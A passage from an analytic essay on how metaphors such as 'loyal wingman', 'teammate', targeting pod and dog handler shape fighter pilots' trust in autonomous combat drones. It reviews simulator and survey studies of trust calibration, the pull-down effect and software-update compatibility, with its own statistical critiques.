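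The word "wingman" puts the pilot firmly in charge. Suppose a drone must wait for the lead's "press", as a human wingman does, and is ready to fire in one second, but the pilot takes five to answer. A commander who is losing aircraft has a reason to shorten the wait, perhaps by letting the pilot approve a whole group of targets in advance. The drone would still be a wingman and the pilot still a lead, but the pilot would decide less and less. The National Academies cite a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful human control, one of which is that the person has time to engage with the system and alter its behaviour, and a lead without that time would not meet it.

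Wood and colleagues offer this as a forecast and have no data on CCA pilots to support it. The word might instead have the opposite effect. An air force that took the comparison seriously would find it harder to defend a drone that attacked without its lead's permission, since no human wingman is allowed to do that.

### The quarrel over "teammate"

The wider argument about calling machines teammates is older than the CCA programme. The best-known critic of the term, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, asked whether designers could deliver the perfect teammate or sidekick, or whether users would be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". In the book excerpt *The case against tomorrow's robots looking like people*, he objected that human teammates are very different from computers and proposed calling devices under human control "tele-bots".

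His proposed term, "tele-bot", fits the drones less well than his objection does. It suggests a machine that its operator controls directly, but a CCA pilot has much less control than that, especially if jamming cuts the datalink. A pilot who took the term literally would overestimate his own control, which could be as dangerous as overestimating the drone's skill.

The National Academies' committee counted Groom and Nass among those who had made similar points earlier. In 2007 they argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and so might prove untrustworthy, and that people would reject them from their teams. This predicts too little trust, whereas the sceptic about wingmen predicts too much. Both could be right about the same pilot, who might trust the drone too much before its first bad mistake and too little afterwards. Even so, we can't tell from an inflated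 expectation alone which of these errors a pilot will make.

Robbins, who co-wrote *Stop Saying "AI"*, had earlier questioned the language of partnership in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), written with Katie Evans and Joanna Bryson. The paper argues that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, or at least parties that behave as if they were. That sits awkwardly with the Air Force's official replacement for "loyal wingman", which begins with the word "collaborative". "Wingman" fits better, because a wingman is understood to be the lead's subordinate.

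The National Academies' committee heard these objections and kept the metaphor. It denied that calling a person and an AI system a team implies that they are equal in ability, responsibility or authority, and pointed out that armed forces already work with animals. It also thought the metaphor useful because it makes designers state what a good teammate must do and then try to build one. Penney makes much the same case for "wingman" as a specification.

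This defence works for the people who write and read the specification. The committee recommended the metaphor for research and design, where everyone can see which criteria the machine has not met. But Shneiderman asked about users, whom the committee's answer mostly leaves out, and a pilot in a squadron gets the word without the criteria.

The committee's definition of a team is also strict. It excludes tools such as a rifle or a map, however much a soldier relies on them, because their capabilities are not interdependent with the soldier's. It also excludes a group of people who each report separately to a superior officer and receive separate orders. Four CCAs that sent their sensor data to one pilot and waited for instructions would closely fit that description, and they would not be a team even with a human in every cockpit. To qualify, they would have to adjust to each other and to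 the pilot, and cover for one another when something went wrong.

Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, called the choice between "tool" and "teammate" a worthy academic pursuit that had proved "quite sterile" in practice, and proposed "sidekick" instead. That word may help guide designers, but it is one of those that Shneiderman thought would mislead users.

### Pods and weapons

The plainest alternative to "wingman" came from Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, who said in March 2023 that one way to think of CCAs was "as remotely controlled versions of the targeting pods, electronic warfare pods, or weapons" that crewed aircraft carry under their wings. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Kendall outlines clear path for modernizing Air, Space Forces* records the remark. A year earlier he had spoken of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team, so he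 evidently found both descriptions useful. The comparison to pods was particularly useful that week because he was about to ask for money for the drones, and nobody worries that pods will replace fighters. In the same speech he promised that the drones would not affect the planned number of crewed fighters.

Comparing the drone to a targeting pod helps with trust. Pilots ask whether a pod works, how far it sees and what it does badly in cloud, and calibrating trust well requires such questions about particular functions. No pilot takes a pod's silence to mean that the plan is sound, so a pilot who thought of the drone as a pod would keep watching for trouble personally.

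"Tele-bot" becomes misleading when the software starts making choices, and "remotely controlled" has the same fault. Wood and colleagues use "full mission autonomy" for systems that receive a broad goal, then develop and carry out a plan of attack. One of their examples is Centaur, software by the German company Helsing, which took over the flying and the air combat in a Saab Gripen E fighter against another Gripen with a pilot. A person on board supervised the test. Because Centaur was flying a crewed jet, the test is limited evidence about CCAs, but it does show software manoeuvring against an opponent, which a targeting pod cannot do.

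Thinking of such a system as equipment protects a pilot against expecting too much judgement from it, but the pilot can still overtrust it by expecting too much consistency. People expect equipment to do the same thing each time, and a program that chooses its own manoeuvres may respond quite differently to two similar situations. A pilot who thinks of it as a wingman would at least be aware that it might do something unexpected.

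### Which steps are open to test

The sceptic's argument is partly empirical and partly about what "wingman" should mean. No experiment can settle whether the word should stand for Vicars's four modest tasks or for all seven duties, so an air force has to decide.

Researchers could easily test what the word leads pilots to expect. They could describe the same aircraft to three groups of pilots, calling it a loyal wingman to one, a CCA to another and an uncrewed missile carrier to the third, and ask how many times in a hundred it would perform each duty correctly. If the three groups gave the same figures, that would support the reply that pilots know the word is shorthand. The survey would depend on separating the name from its effect. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (2026), a study of attitudes to working with AI, distinguishes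 cues that invite people to see something human in a machine, such as a role name, from whether people then do so.

A harder trial is needed to test whether the software can do the duties that take judgement. Testers would have to make the plan fail during a flight, in a way nobody had briefed, and record whether the drone reported it. They would also have to count false alarms, because a drone that called off every mission would catch every failed plan but be useless.

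The remaining step in the objection is that pilots who expect too much of a machine will check it too little. In *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) included the Loyal Wingman among his examples of military AI and argued that people who see a machine as more capable than it is may become complacent when they work with it. His evidence was that drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, and closer to the car in front, than drivers without them. But people don't call antilock brakes teammates, and those drivers still seem to have relied on them, so the example supports the fear of overreliance without showing that the word contributes to it. Johnson also argued that human terms can help pilots anticipate what a machine will do, and he recommended teaching soldiers about the risks and benefits of humanising machines.

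Researchers could test this step by changing a drone's name, keeping its software the same, and measuring how often pilots check it. Some experiments on labels have tried something similar with other machines. The pilots would have to fly with the drone long enough to see it make mistakes, because a difference that disappeared after a few flights would matter much less.

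## The alternative of a handler and a trained animal

Another description puts the drone somewhere between a pod and a colleague. In this view, the pilot supervises an agent, meaning software that chooses how to carry out an order, much as a handler supervises a trained dog. A dog differs from equipment because it may do something its handler never planned, and from a comrade because nobody expects it to explain itself or question an order. A test pilot and a philosopher both made this comparison in the summer of 2026 and drew rather different lessons from it.

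### Smart or broken

Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A, and now works at the headquarters of Air Combat Command. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) wrote that his greatest challenge in the flight tests came when a single keystroke turned him from a pilot into "something like a dog handler". Test pilots learn to stop when a machine surprises them, but with this software a surprising action might be right, or it might be a wrong turn of the kind he had to correct in flight.

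Aircrews normally treat unexpected behavior as a malfunction, which makes sense for older aircraft. A conventional drone that loses its link, for example, follows fixed steps that its crew knows in advance. In Search's counterexample, a patrol area loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an autonomous agent might cut across the area to cover more ground, and the operator would have to work out whether that was "smart or broken".

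Search reviewed three draft volumes of CCA operating manuals but found no guidance that teaches operators to make this judgement. He wants a single manual for supervising agents, whatever aircraft they fly. The Air Force already has manuals that cover one mission, such as flight testing or evacuating patients by air, across many aircraft types.

The manual would rank tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A pilot with 20 years of supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2 bomber's stealth mission. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might switch to bombing quite easily but do worse at supporting troops inside an area of another shape. Search would therefore classify tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release, and ignore traditional mission names.

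He would also state the risk of each task as a probability. Simulator tests could measure how reliably the agent performs each task under different conditions, and operators would then judge how closely those conditions, including sensor data quality, matched those they expected.

Finally, the manual would account for how much attention the operator can spare. A pilot chasing an enemy fighter at full speed may have time for one command every five minutes, and Search would rate a task as harder for the agent if it needs commands more often than that. Penney had left open the problem that pilots are least able to direct a drone closely when it most needs close direction. Search's manual would partly solve this by having the Air Force decide before take-off which tasks a busy pilot may hand over at all.

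To illustrate the difficulty of judging surprises, suppose a drone gets 10 of every 100 actions wrong. The pilot is surprised by 8 of the wrong actions and 10 of the 90 right ones, so 8 of the 18 surprises, or 44%, are faults. A pilot who cancels every surprising action would cancel 10 good actions to stop 8 bad ones.

If the pilot has flown with the drone long enough to expect eight of its ten odd but sound choices, only ten surprises are left, and eight of them are errors. Surprise is now a good warning, although the drone hasn't changed. The pilot still misses the other two errors because they looked normal from the start, so Search's question helps only with errors that look strange.

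### What a dog handler knows

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Nathan Gabriel Wood, 2026) is mainly about the value of that kind of familiarity. Wood argues that people working with opaque AI in war should see themselves as its handlers rather than its users. Wood doesn't think a system's opacity, the fact that people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to outputs, rules out trust. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and a dog's owner may trust it far more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing much less about why dogs behave as they do.

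*Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (2025), on teams of animals, people and machines, cites a 2016 paper that had already treated human-animal teams as an analogue for future human-robot teams. Wood adds an account of what the handler should do at each stage of the system's life, based mostly on combat assault dogs. He prefers the dog to two other comparisons in the military literature, the child soldier and the centaur. Child soldiers are too unpredictable to be a fair comparison, and using them is a moral horror. The centaur, half human and half horse, suggests a fusion of person and machine, which obscures the fact that the machine can do things its operator never intended.

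Military dog handlers train with their dogs, and Wood wants the future handlers of an AI system to be present while it is learning. He wants them to know what data it learns from, see the mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. He points out that someone who simply buys a trained dog can't fully expect it to obey, and he thinks the same is true of someone who buys a trained AI.

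Handlers also learn the limits of a particular animal. Wood imagines someone telling two Labradors to fetch, one trained to retrieve for hunters and the other to guide a blind person. The hunting dog runs straight for the object, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Two CCAs of the same type might differ similarly if they run different companies' mission autonomy.

After a mission, handlers stay for the troubleshooting. Wood expects them to help technicians find faults faster, and he would give them some say in how engineers retrain the system. They would also learn what went wrong and what the engineers did about it, which a pilot who only receives the repaired aircraft might never find out.

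Wood calls this a sketch and offers no experiment to show that it works. Its weakest part is the step from familiarity to good judgement. He concedes in a note that the trust people gain from familiarity may not make them better at predicting behaviour, which also takes some technical knowledge.

Research on drivers gives some reason to worry about this. *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (Kim, 2024) found that people who had experienced a system that warns of collisions and intervenes were more confident that they understood it but did not understand it better. Experience with a system that assists with driving control did improve understanding, though not necessarily confidence. One possible reason is that collision systems rarely act, so drivers see little to learn from. If so, flying with a CCA would teach a pilot a lot about how it holds formation,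 which it does on every flight, but little about whether it would notice a failed plan. The pilot might still come to feel equally sure about both.

### Which kinds of trust carry over

Wood divides trust into two kinds, following Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words people use about trust. People may trust someone or something as capable or reliable, which is performance trust, or as sincere or ethical, which is moral trust.

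Capability and reliability carry over to machines easily enough, because testers can run an opaque system under many conditions and count its successes. Wood thinks something like ethical trust can carry over too, though he admits the term is awkward for a machine. A system could earn it by consistently holding back when a target is unclear or when many civilians might die. The same system might look less reliable to someone who counts only successful strikes.

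He expects one kind of trust, sincerity, to be lost with a machine. He argues that dogs can show sincerity, whereas a machine that gives the right cues may seem to its handler to be merely following its programming. He considers this a real loss because sincerity can steady the other kinds of trust. Loyalty seems to me to belong with sincerity, so a comparison with dogs that excludes sincerity also excludes the quality that the term "loyal wingman" implies.

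Handling seems a poor fit for attritable aircraft, since a pilot may lose a drone before getting to know it. Wood worries more that pilots who do get to know a drone won't risk it. He cites a 2009 news report about a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. To address both problems, he proposes pairing the handler with a program that is loaded into whichever airframe is going to fly, so the handler keeps the same partner if the aircraft is shot down.

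The Air Force has already built much of what this would require. Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) reported that the service had put outside companies' mission autonomy into both prototypes through its government-owned architecture. But the Air Force intends to use that architecture to change software, which is the opposite of keeping a handler with one animal. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, said it would let the best algorithms reach troops rapidly, whichever vendor wrote them. Later that month a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. For a handler, this would be like having the dog replaced partway through a task.

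So Wood's answer depends on the Air Force letting a pilot keep the same software long enough to know it. The Air Force has not promised this, and the architecture is designed mainly so that nobody has to keep the same software.

### When the dog changes overnight

Even a pilot who kept one company's software would have to deal with new versions of it. A dog changes slowly, so what it did last month is a fair guide to next month. Wood notes that a dog may err out of fear or frenzy, usually in one particular situation, while a program may err because of a coding mistake, jamming or bad training data, and a single error may point to a larger fault. Networked aircraft can also spread a failure among themselves. Search similarly says that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still go wrong if its latest update contained a bug. Neither writer says much about what an update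 does to the experience the handler has built up.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't understand how or why an update changed a system. His main example is a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume the newer diagnosis is better.

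In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had online workers sort 150 objects into defective and sound ones, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead get the correct answer without the AI, for no gain or loss. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning where the AI went wrong, for example on blue squares.

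Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error. If the new version failed on objects the old one had got right, they did worse than they would have with no update. Their performance settled again once they had learned the new pattern, but a pilot might have to relearn it in combat. The workers weren't experts and had a few cents at stake, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for pilots.

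The same thing can happen to a pilot, again with invented numbers. Suppose a drone makes 10 errors in 100 actions, all among 20 actions that the pilot has learned to check. The pilot checks those 20 and catches every error. An update then cuts the errors to five but moves them into the other 80 actions. The pilot still checks the usual 20 and misses all five. If a missed error is as bad as the burden of making 20 checks, the total burden has risen from the equivalent of 20 checks to 120, although the drone makes half as many errors.

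Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure that would reveal this. Their compatibility score is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

An update that adds no new errors scores 1. The drone in the example would score 85/90, or 0.94, even though every new error falls where the pilot has stopped checking. Because an average can hide this, a squadron would need a separate score for each task. When the researchers retrained a program that predicts deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved, but its score was only 0.40. They also showed that developers can penalise new errors during training, often making updates considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

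Pilots might not notice that an update had made the software worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent as it moved around a simple grid, collecting balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, most of them watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. When an update did so, people who watched both versions on the board where they had just corrected the agent chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who watched a board on which the versions differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

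This matters for Wood's advice that handlers take part in troubleshooting. A pilot who reports a fault would probably want to see the repaired software fly the same mission again, and that replay may show a real improvement without showing where the software has become worse. Having a say in the retraining might also make pilots too confident that it worked. The participants were not pilots, and a grid with balls and lava is very different from air combat, but a squadron could copy the better method by asking engineers for the situations in which the old and new versions differ most.

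Air forces could also stop updating the software during a deployment, but Hatherley explains that systems get worse when conditions move away from those in their training data, and in war an enemy will try to cause such changes. Air forces could instead let each pilot's copy learn separately, which would be closer to owning a dog, but then a pilot who borrowed another squadron's drone wouldn't know how it behaved. Identical copies also have an advantage over dogs, because hundreds of pilots can pool what they learn about one version.

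Updates are therefore a bigger problem for Wood's kind of trust than for Search's. Wood wants handlers to rely on a "feel" for the system, which a software update can't supply. Search thinks mathematics may serve operators better than intuition, and engineers can rerun simulations to produce new probabilities before the next flight, though the accuracy of those probabilities would still depend on the simulator.

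### A handler who says "teammate"

Wood still uses the language of partnership. He wants handlers to see AI systems as teammates, not tools, and says this holds whether or not the machines are really agents. Search also still writes of an "autonomous wingman".

Because a dog can't report a failed plan as a human wingman is supposed to, its handler has to watch for trouble, know what tends to upset the dog and decide when to keep it on the leash. A pilot who thought of a drone this way would not be reassured just because it had reported no problem.

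But watching takes attention, and a fighter pilot has less to spare than a dog handler. The handler's main job is the dog, which is usually close enough for the handler to see its ears and tail. The pilot also has to fly a fighter, and may not be able to see the drones. A pilot could accept everything in Wood's paper and still lack the time and cues to act on it. Search's manual is more realistic here because it treats the pilot's attention as limited from the start.

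The comparison could also cause overtrust. People are fond of dogs, and Wood accepts that comparing a machine to a familiar animal might lead them to examine it less closely or trust it more than it deserves. He leaves that question to psychologists. A survey that gave the same aircraft different names could test this by telling one group of pilots they were its handlers.

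## How fighter pilots judge drone wingmen in surveys and simulators

Search and Wood both wrote about how pilots ought to judge an autonomous aircraft, but only a few studies have measured how pilots do judge one. In the largest, 74 pilots rated human wingmen, not drones. The simulator studies that tested military pilots had between 13 and 17 each.

To judge whether pilots' trust in a machine is well calibrated, a researcher has to know both how much they trust it and how reliable it is. Reliability is easy to know in a simulator, because the experimenters decide when the machine will fail. Trust is harder to measure, because nobody can say what error rate a rating of, for example, 5 out of 7 corresponds to. These studies can therefore show whether trust rises and falls with reliability, but seldom whether it is at the right level.

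### The human benchmark

In 2018 researchers published a survey of 74 operational F-16 pilots, who had flown 1,700 hours on average. The pilots rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would trust each of three kinds of human wingman, one unfamiliar and inexperienced, one unfamiliar but experienced, and one familiar and experienced.

Trust rose at each step, and the overall effect was very large (F(1, 73) = 256.39, p < .001). An F value is the ratio of the variation associated with the effect to the leftover variation, so a value near 1 would mean no effect. The single degree of freedom (the 1 in brackets) suggests that the test compared the first rating, for the unfamiliar novice, with the last, for the familiar expert. If so, the average rise in trust was about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the rises (√256.39 ÷ √74). If the rises followed a bell curve, about 97% of pilots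 would have trusted the familiar expert more than the unfamiliar novice.

This result was unsurprising, and the pilots could easily see what the three statements were meant to measure. The survey is more useful for its researchers' warning that tests of a new drone against a human wingman will probably use pilots who already know each other. If the pilots give the drone a 4 and their squadron mate a 6, the gap might mean that they distrust machines, or only that they have known the squadron mate for three years. The researchers suggested comparing the drone with human teams whose members had never flown together, or adding software that helps the person and the machine adapt to each other.

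The fair comparison depends on the question. A commander deciding whether to send a pilot out with a drone or a colleague should compare the drone with a familiar colleague, because that is the real alternative. A researcher who wants to know whether pilots distrust the drone because it is a machine needs to compare it with an unfamiliar human pilot who has a similar record.

The phrase "trust it like a wingman" also seems less clear in light of the survey. The pilots trusted three kinds of human wingman to different degrees, and a newly delivered drone is closest to the kind they trusted least. When Jbeily and others ask aviators to trust drones as much as human wingmen, they presumably mean a wingman the aviator knows and has seen perform. A pilot could accept the comparison and still start out with little trust in a drone if the wingman were a stranger on a first flight.

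The same pilots answered questions about the perfect automation schema, a psychological term for a set of beliefs about how well machines ought to work. Its two parts are high expectations, such as the belief that automated systems rarely make mistakes, and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system that makes one error must be broken. The researchers compared these beliefs with how comfortable the pilots would be with aircraft systems that monitored them. Pilots with stronger all-or-none beliefs were less comfortable with a system that assessed their alertness and with one that changed its behaviour according to their brain activity. A flight lead who thought this way might give up on a drone after one mistake, though the survey did not test that.

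On average, the pilots were moderately comfortable with all the monitoring systems, including those that would act on what they sensed. The researchers doubted that this would last once pilots learned the details, because the survey had not said what sensors the systems would use or what they would do. One reason for the doubt, given in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, is that a system that abruptly took control because it inferred that the pilot was overloaded could surprise the pilot and threaten their professional identity. Surveys about drone wingmen have the same problem, because a pilot who rates an aircraft from a one-line description has to imagine the rest.

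### One bad drone among four

The study closest to the Air Force's plans put pilots in charge of four simulated CCAs at once. Joseph Lyons, the senior scientist for human-machine teaming at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues wanted to know whether one faulty drone would make pilots distrust the others. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect, or sometimes the contagion effect. Mator and Piper presented the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while the team was still collecting data. They traced the effect to a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in the reliable parts. Earlier work had taken place only in laboratories, and Mator and Piper expected the fighter pilots' results to show whether findings from undergraduates also applied to pilots.

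The design distinguishes two theories of trust. Under component-specific trust, a pilot judges each drone by what that drone does. Under system-wide trust, the pilot forms one opinion of the whole group, and one drone's poor performance lowers it.

Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots took part, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. The team had planned for 16. Each pilot flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator, watching four CCAs for odd behaviour, reporting any errors, and finally choosing one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the lag within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, the pilot rated trust and mental demand on seven-point scales.

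Each pilot therefore judged a drone 24 times. Four judgements were of a faulty drone, 12 were of good drones flying alongside a faulty one, and eight were of good drones in a formation with no faults. A pull-down effect would show up as lower trust in good drones that flew with a faulty one than in those that didn't.

The pilots showed no significant drop of that kind, according to Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. They seemed to judge each drone separately. They reported a significantly higher workload for the unreliable drone than for the reliable ones. Pilots who trusted a drone more also reported less workload from it, but the study cannot show which caused the other. Pilots may feel less need to watch a drone they trust, or they may trust a drone more because it is easy to watch.

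The researchers also tried to make the drones seem different from one another. Some formations had only one type of aircraft, called "SNAKE" or "LION", while others had two of each, with suggested differences in what they could do. Neither the names nor the suggested capabilities had a detectable effect on the pilots' trust. Lyons told Dolan that he was surprised and that the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to care about the difference. A later workload experiment used a similar design but gave the drones limited fuel and specialised weapons, with some carrying only bombs.

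This result concerns only names for types of drone, so it doesn't show that names in general don't matter. Every pilot commanded a formation of CCAs, and the researchers did not compare pilots who thought of them as wingmen with pilots who thought of them as equipment.

The fault was mild. A lagging drone is easy to notice, and keeping position is the duty that demands the least judgement. The drone corrected itself and an officer announced any lag the pilot had missed, so nobody had to discover a hidden error. A drone that attacked the wrong target might have affected the pilots' view of the other three drones much more.

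It might also be right for it to do so. Separate judgements are well calibrated if each drone has its own faults, such as a damaged engine. If the drones run the same mission autonomy, one drone's bad decision is evidence about all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the installed version of the software has a fault that makes any drone choose wrongly 40% of the time, while a sound version errs 2% of the time. Before the mission, the chance that a given drone will err is

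0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058, or about 6%.

If the first drone then makes a wrong choice, the chance that the version is faulty rises from 10% to 0.04/0.058, or 69%, and the chance that the next drone will err rises to 28%. A pilot who still trusted the other three as much as before would be trusting them too much. The pull-down effect would therefore be good reasoning after a software fault but an error after an engine fault, so a pilot needs some idea of which kind occurred.

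### What 13 pilots can show

An experiment with 13 people can detect a large effect that appears in almost everyone, especially if it compares each person's results across conditions, as the Air Force study did. Failing to find an effect in such a small group is much weaker evidence that none exists.

Suppose the difference between each pilot's trust in the clean formations and in the good drones flying beside a faulty one had a standard deviation, across pilots, of one point on the seven-point scale. With 13 pilots, the 95% confidence interval around the average difference would extend 2.18 × 1/√13, or about 0.6 of a point, in each direction. Even if the observed average difference were zero, the pilots' trust in the good drones might really have fallen by half a point. The standard deviation is an assumption, but any result of "no significant effect" from a sample this small could miss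 a real effect.

Small samples also miss uncommon reactions. If one pilot in ten gave up on the whole formation after a single error, a sample of 13 would have a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of including no such pilots, while an air force with hundreds of CCA pilots would have dozens. Thirteen pilots are also too few to show whether young lieutenants differ from retired colonels. Lyons called the work "just one study, with a pretty small sample size" and said other researchers needed to repeat it.

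Recruiting students instead would give a larger sample, but students have never led a formation. For a question about expert judgement, 13 experienced pilots may well be more informative than 200 undergraduates, if readers treat the result as a first estimate.

### Trust rated during the mission

The Air Force pilots rated their trust after each scenario, when they already knew how it had ended. A pilot who trusted a drone for ten minutes and then saw it fail might give it a low rating that didn't reflect the earlier trust. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tried to solve this with the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), a single rating from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust) that people can change at any time during the task. If they have not touched it for a while, a prompt appears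 on the screen.

They tested CONS in a simulated search for tornado survivors in Houston. Twenty-eight people, only five of whom had worked as pilots or sensor operators of drones, directed either four or eight drones for 12 minutes at a time. Software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good ones and poor ones that might send a drone into smoke. Nobody told the participants about the switches. They could read a suggestion before deciding, accept it unread (a sign of high trust) or reject it unread (a sign of very low trust).

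Participants accepted suggestions unread more often when the latest rating was high, but they rarely did so. Out of 841 sets of suggestions, they read 81% before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread, less than 3% of the total. Critics of the wingman framing worry about this kind of blind acceptance. Hartzler and colleagues attributed the frequent checking to a fairly light workload, and a pilot under attack would have less time to check.

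People who saw poor suggestions at the start of a mission rejected more of the good ones later (2.68 on average, against 2.05 for people who saw good suggestions first). This is undertrust, because they turned down useful help. Only 15 of the 28 participants reported noticing any differences in the quality of the suggestions. Participants' trust ratings had no meaningful relation to how well they found and supplied survivors.

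Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, then moved CONS into an F-16 simulator with a tablet for commanding four CCAs. The participants were 14 people with military flying backgrounds and 14 with little or no flying experience. The pilots had flown various aircraft, including F-15s, F-35s and Apache helicopters, and averaged about 1,600 flight hours. Each mission was to suppress enemy air defences and lasted up to 15 minutes.

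Each mission had five radar contacts, some of them real targets and some decoys. The tablet combined the four drones' sensor readings into a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each contact, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some scores misleading, but a suspicious participant could check each drone's readings separately. After the participant attacked or dismissed a contact, a message showed whether the decision was correct. In two of the four missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and the participant had to steer around them.

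The missions differed in when the recommendations were right, and the trust ratings fell into two groups. Scielzo and Lin reported the order in their results.

| Mission | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Low |
| 2 | Right | Right | High |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | High |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Low |

Ratings averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions 2 and 3, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. People also followed more recommendations and identified more contacts correctly in missions 2 and 3, though the gain in correct identifications is partly automatic, because good advice leads to right answers. Trust was higher when the advice was better, which is the most encouraging finding here for people who hope pilots will calibrate their trust to a CCA. However, a message told participants the correct answer after every decision, whereas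 a pilot in combat may never learn whether a destroyed radar was a decoy.

In mission 3, the software began well and then misled the participants twice, yet their average trust remained high and was not significantly different from that in the mission where the software was right throughout. Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy anchored trust and that later changes did not significantly alter it. If that is true of real CCAs, pilots could dangerously overtrust a drone that performs well early in a sortie, even after an enemy starts jamming its sensors. They could also undertrust a drone that starts badly, as in the tornado experiment.

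The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Average trust over a whole mission can stay high even if trust falls sharply at the end, and the recommendations in mission 3 were mostly good. The paper's design table and results also give different orders for the right and wrong recommendations in missions 3 and 4. Since the claim depends largely on mission 3, somebody should repeat the experiment and report separate ratings from before and after the software change.

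The statistics also make the sample look bigger than it was, because the analysis seems to have treated each mission as if a different person had flown it. The comparison between good and bad missions is reported as F(1, 84), but a test that compared each of the 28 people with themselves would have 27 error degrees of freedom, not 84. The gap of nearly one and a half points is so large that it would almost certainly remain significant under a stricter test, but some of the weaker results might not.

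The trust measure CONS had no significant relation to how accurately people identified contacts or how often they followed recommendations. A trust questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission was significantly related to both, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.48. But by then they knew how the mission had gone, so their success could have caused their trust instead of the other way round. The paper's discussion describes both measures as related to performance, which its results don't support for CONS.

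The pilots scored higher than the non-pilots on a general questionnaire about their inclination to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), and they made more of the positive comments about the CCAs. But the pilots were 50 years old on average and the others 33, so the study cannot separate the effect of flying from that of age or career. Scielzo and Lin, who recommend that others use CONS, both work for CAE USA, a company that develops military training and paid for the study, so confirmation from another laboratory would be useful.

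### Measuring trust through choices

If ratings are hard to interpret, researchers can instead watch how pilots use the drones. *Autonomous Flight Testbed (AFT)* (Holec, Hockensmith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator built by the U.S. Air Force Academy that would allow this. A person flies an F-35 alongside three autonomous F-16s and has to destroy three missile sites. The pilot can send the F-16s, attack the sites personally, or combine the two. How the pilot divides the work measures reliance directly, without a questionnaire.

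A second scenario adds another missile site and two enemy aircraft, and forces the pilot to use the F-16s to complete the mission. This would be a good test of workload but a worse test of trust, because a pilot with no other option will send the drones even if he expects them to fail.

Holec and colleagues reported only a dry run with six cadets, who had 0 to 17 hours of flying. The cadets tried the easier scenario, and the team changed the controls in response to their comments. The paper reports no trust scores, so it is evidence about how to run such an experiment but not about how pilots judge drones.

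The Brazilian paper *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposed measuring how a drone flies, then asking military pilots in a simulator whether the measurements matched their impressions. Some measures concern how natural the flying looks, including how smoothly the drone changes speed. Others concern comfort, such as how close it comes to the pilot and how often it creates a risk of collision. The plan has produced no published data from pilots so far. A drone that flies smoothly, as a person would, may feel like a trustworthy wingman without being any better at choosing targets.

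One of the comfort measures records a risk whenever the drone comes within half a nautical mile, about 3,000 feet, of the crewed aircraft. That suits the basic American formation, which is wider, but a wingman who rightly moved in close before entering cloud would get a worse score.

### When stated trust does not predict use

A US Army study directly tested the assumption behind most of this research, that trust affects what pilots do, and found no support for it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recruited 17 Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did four jobs at once at a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any job to automation at any time, and the computer sometimes prompted them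 to do so when their performance slipped.

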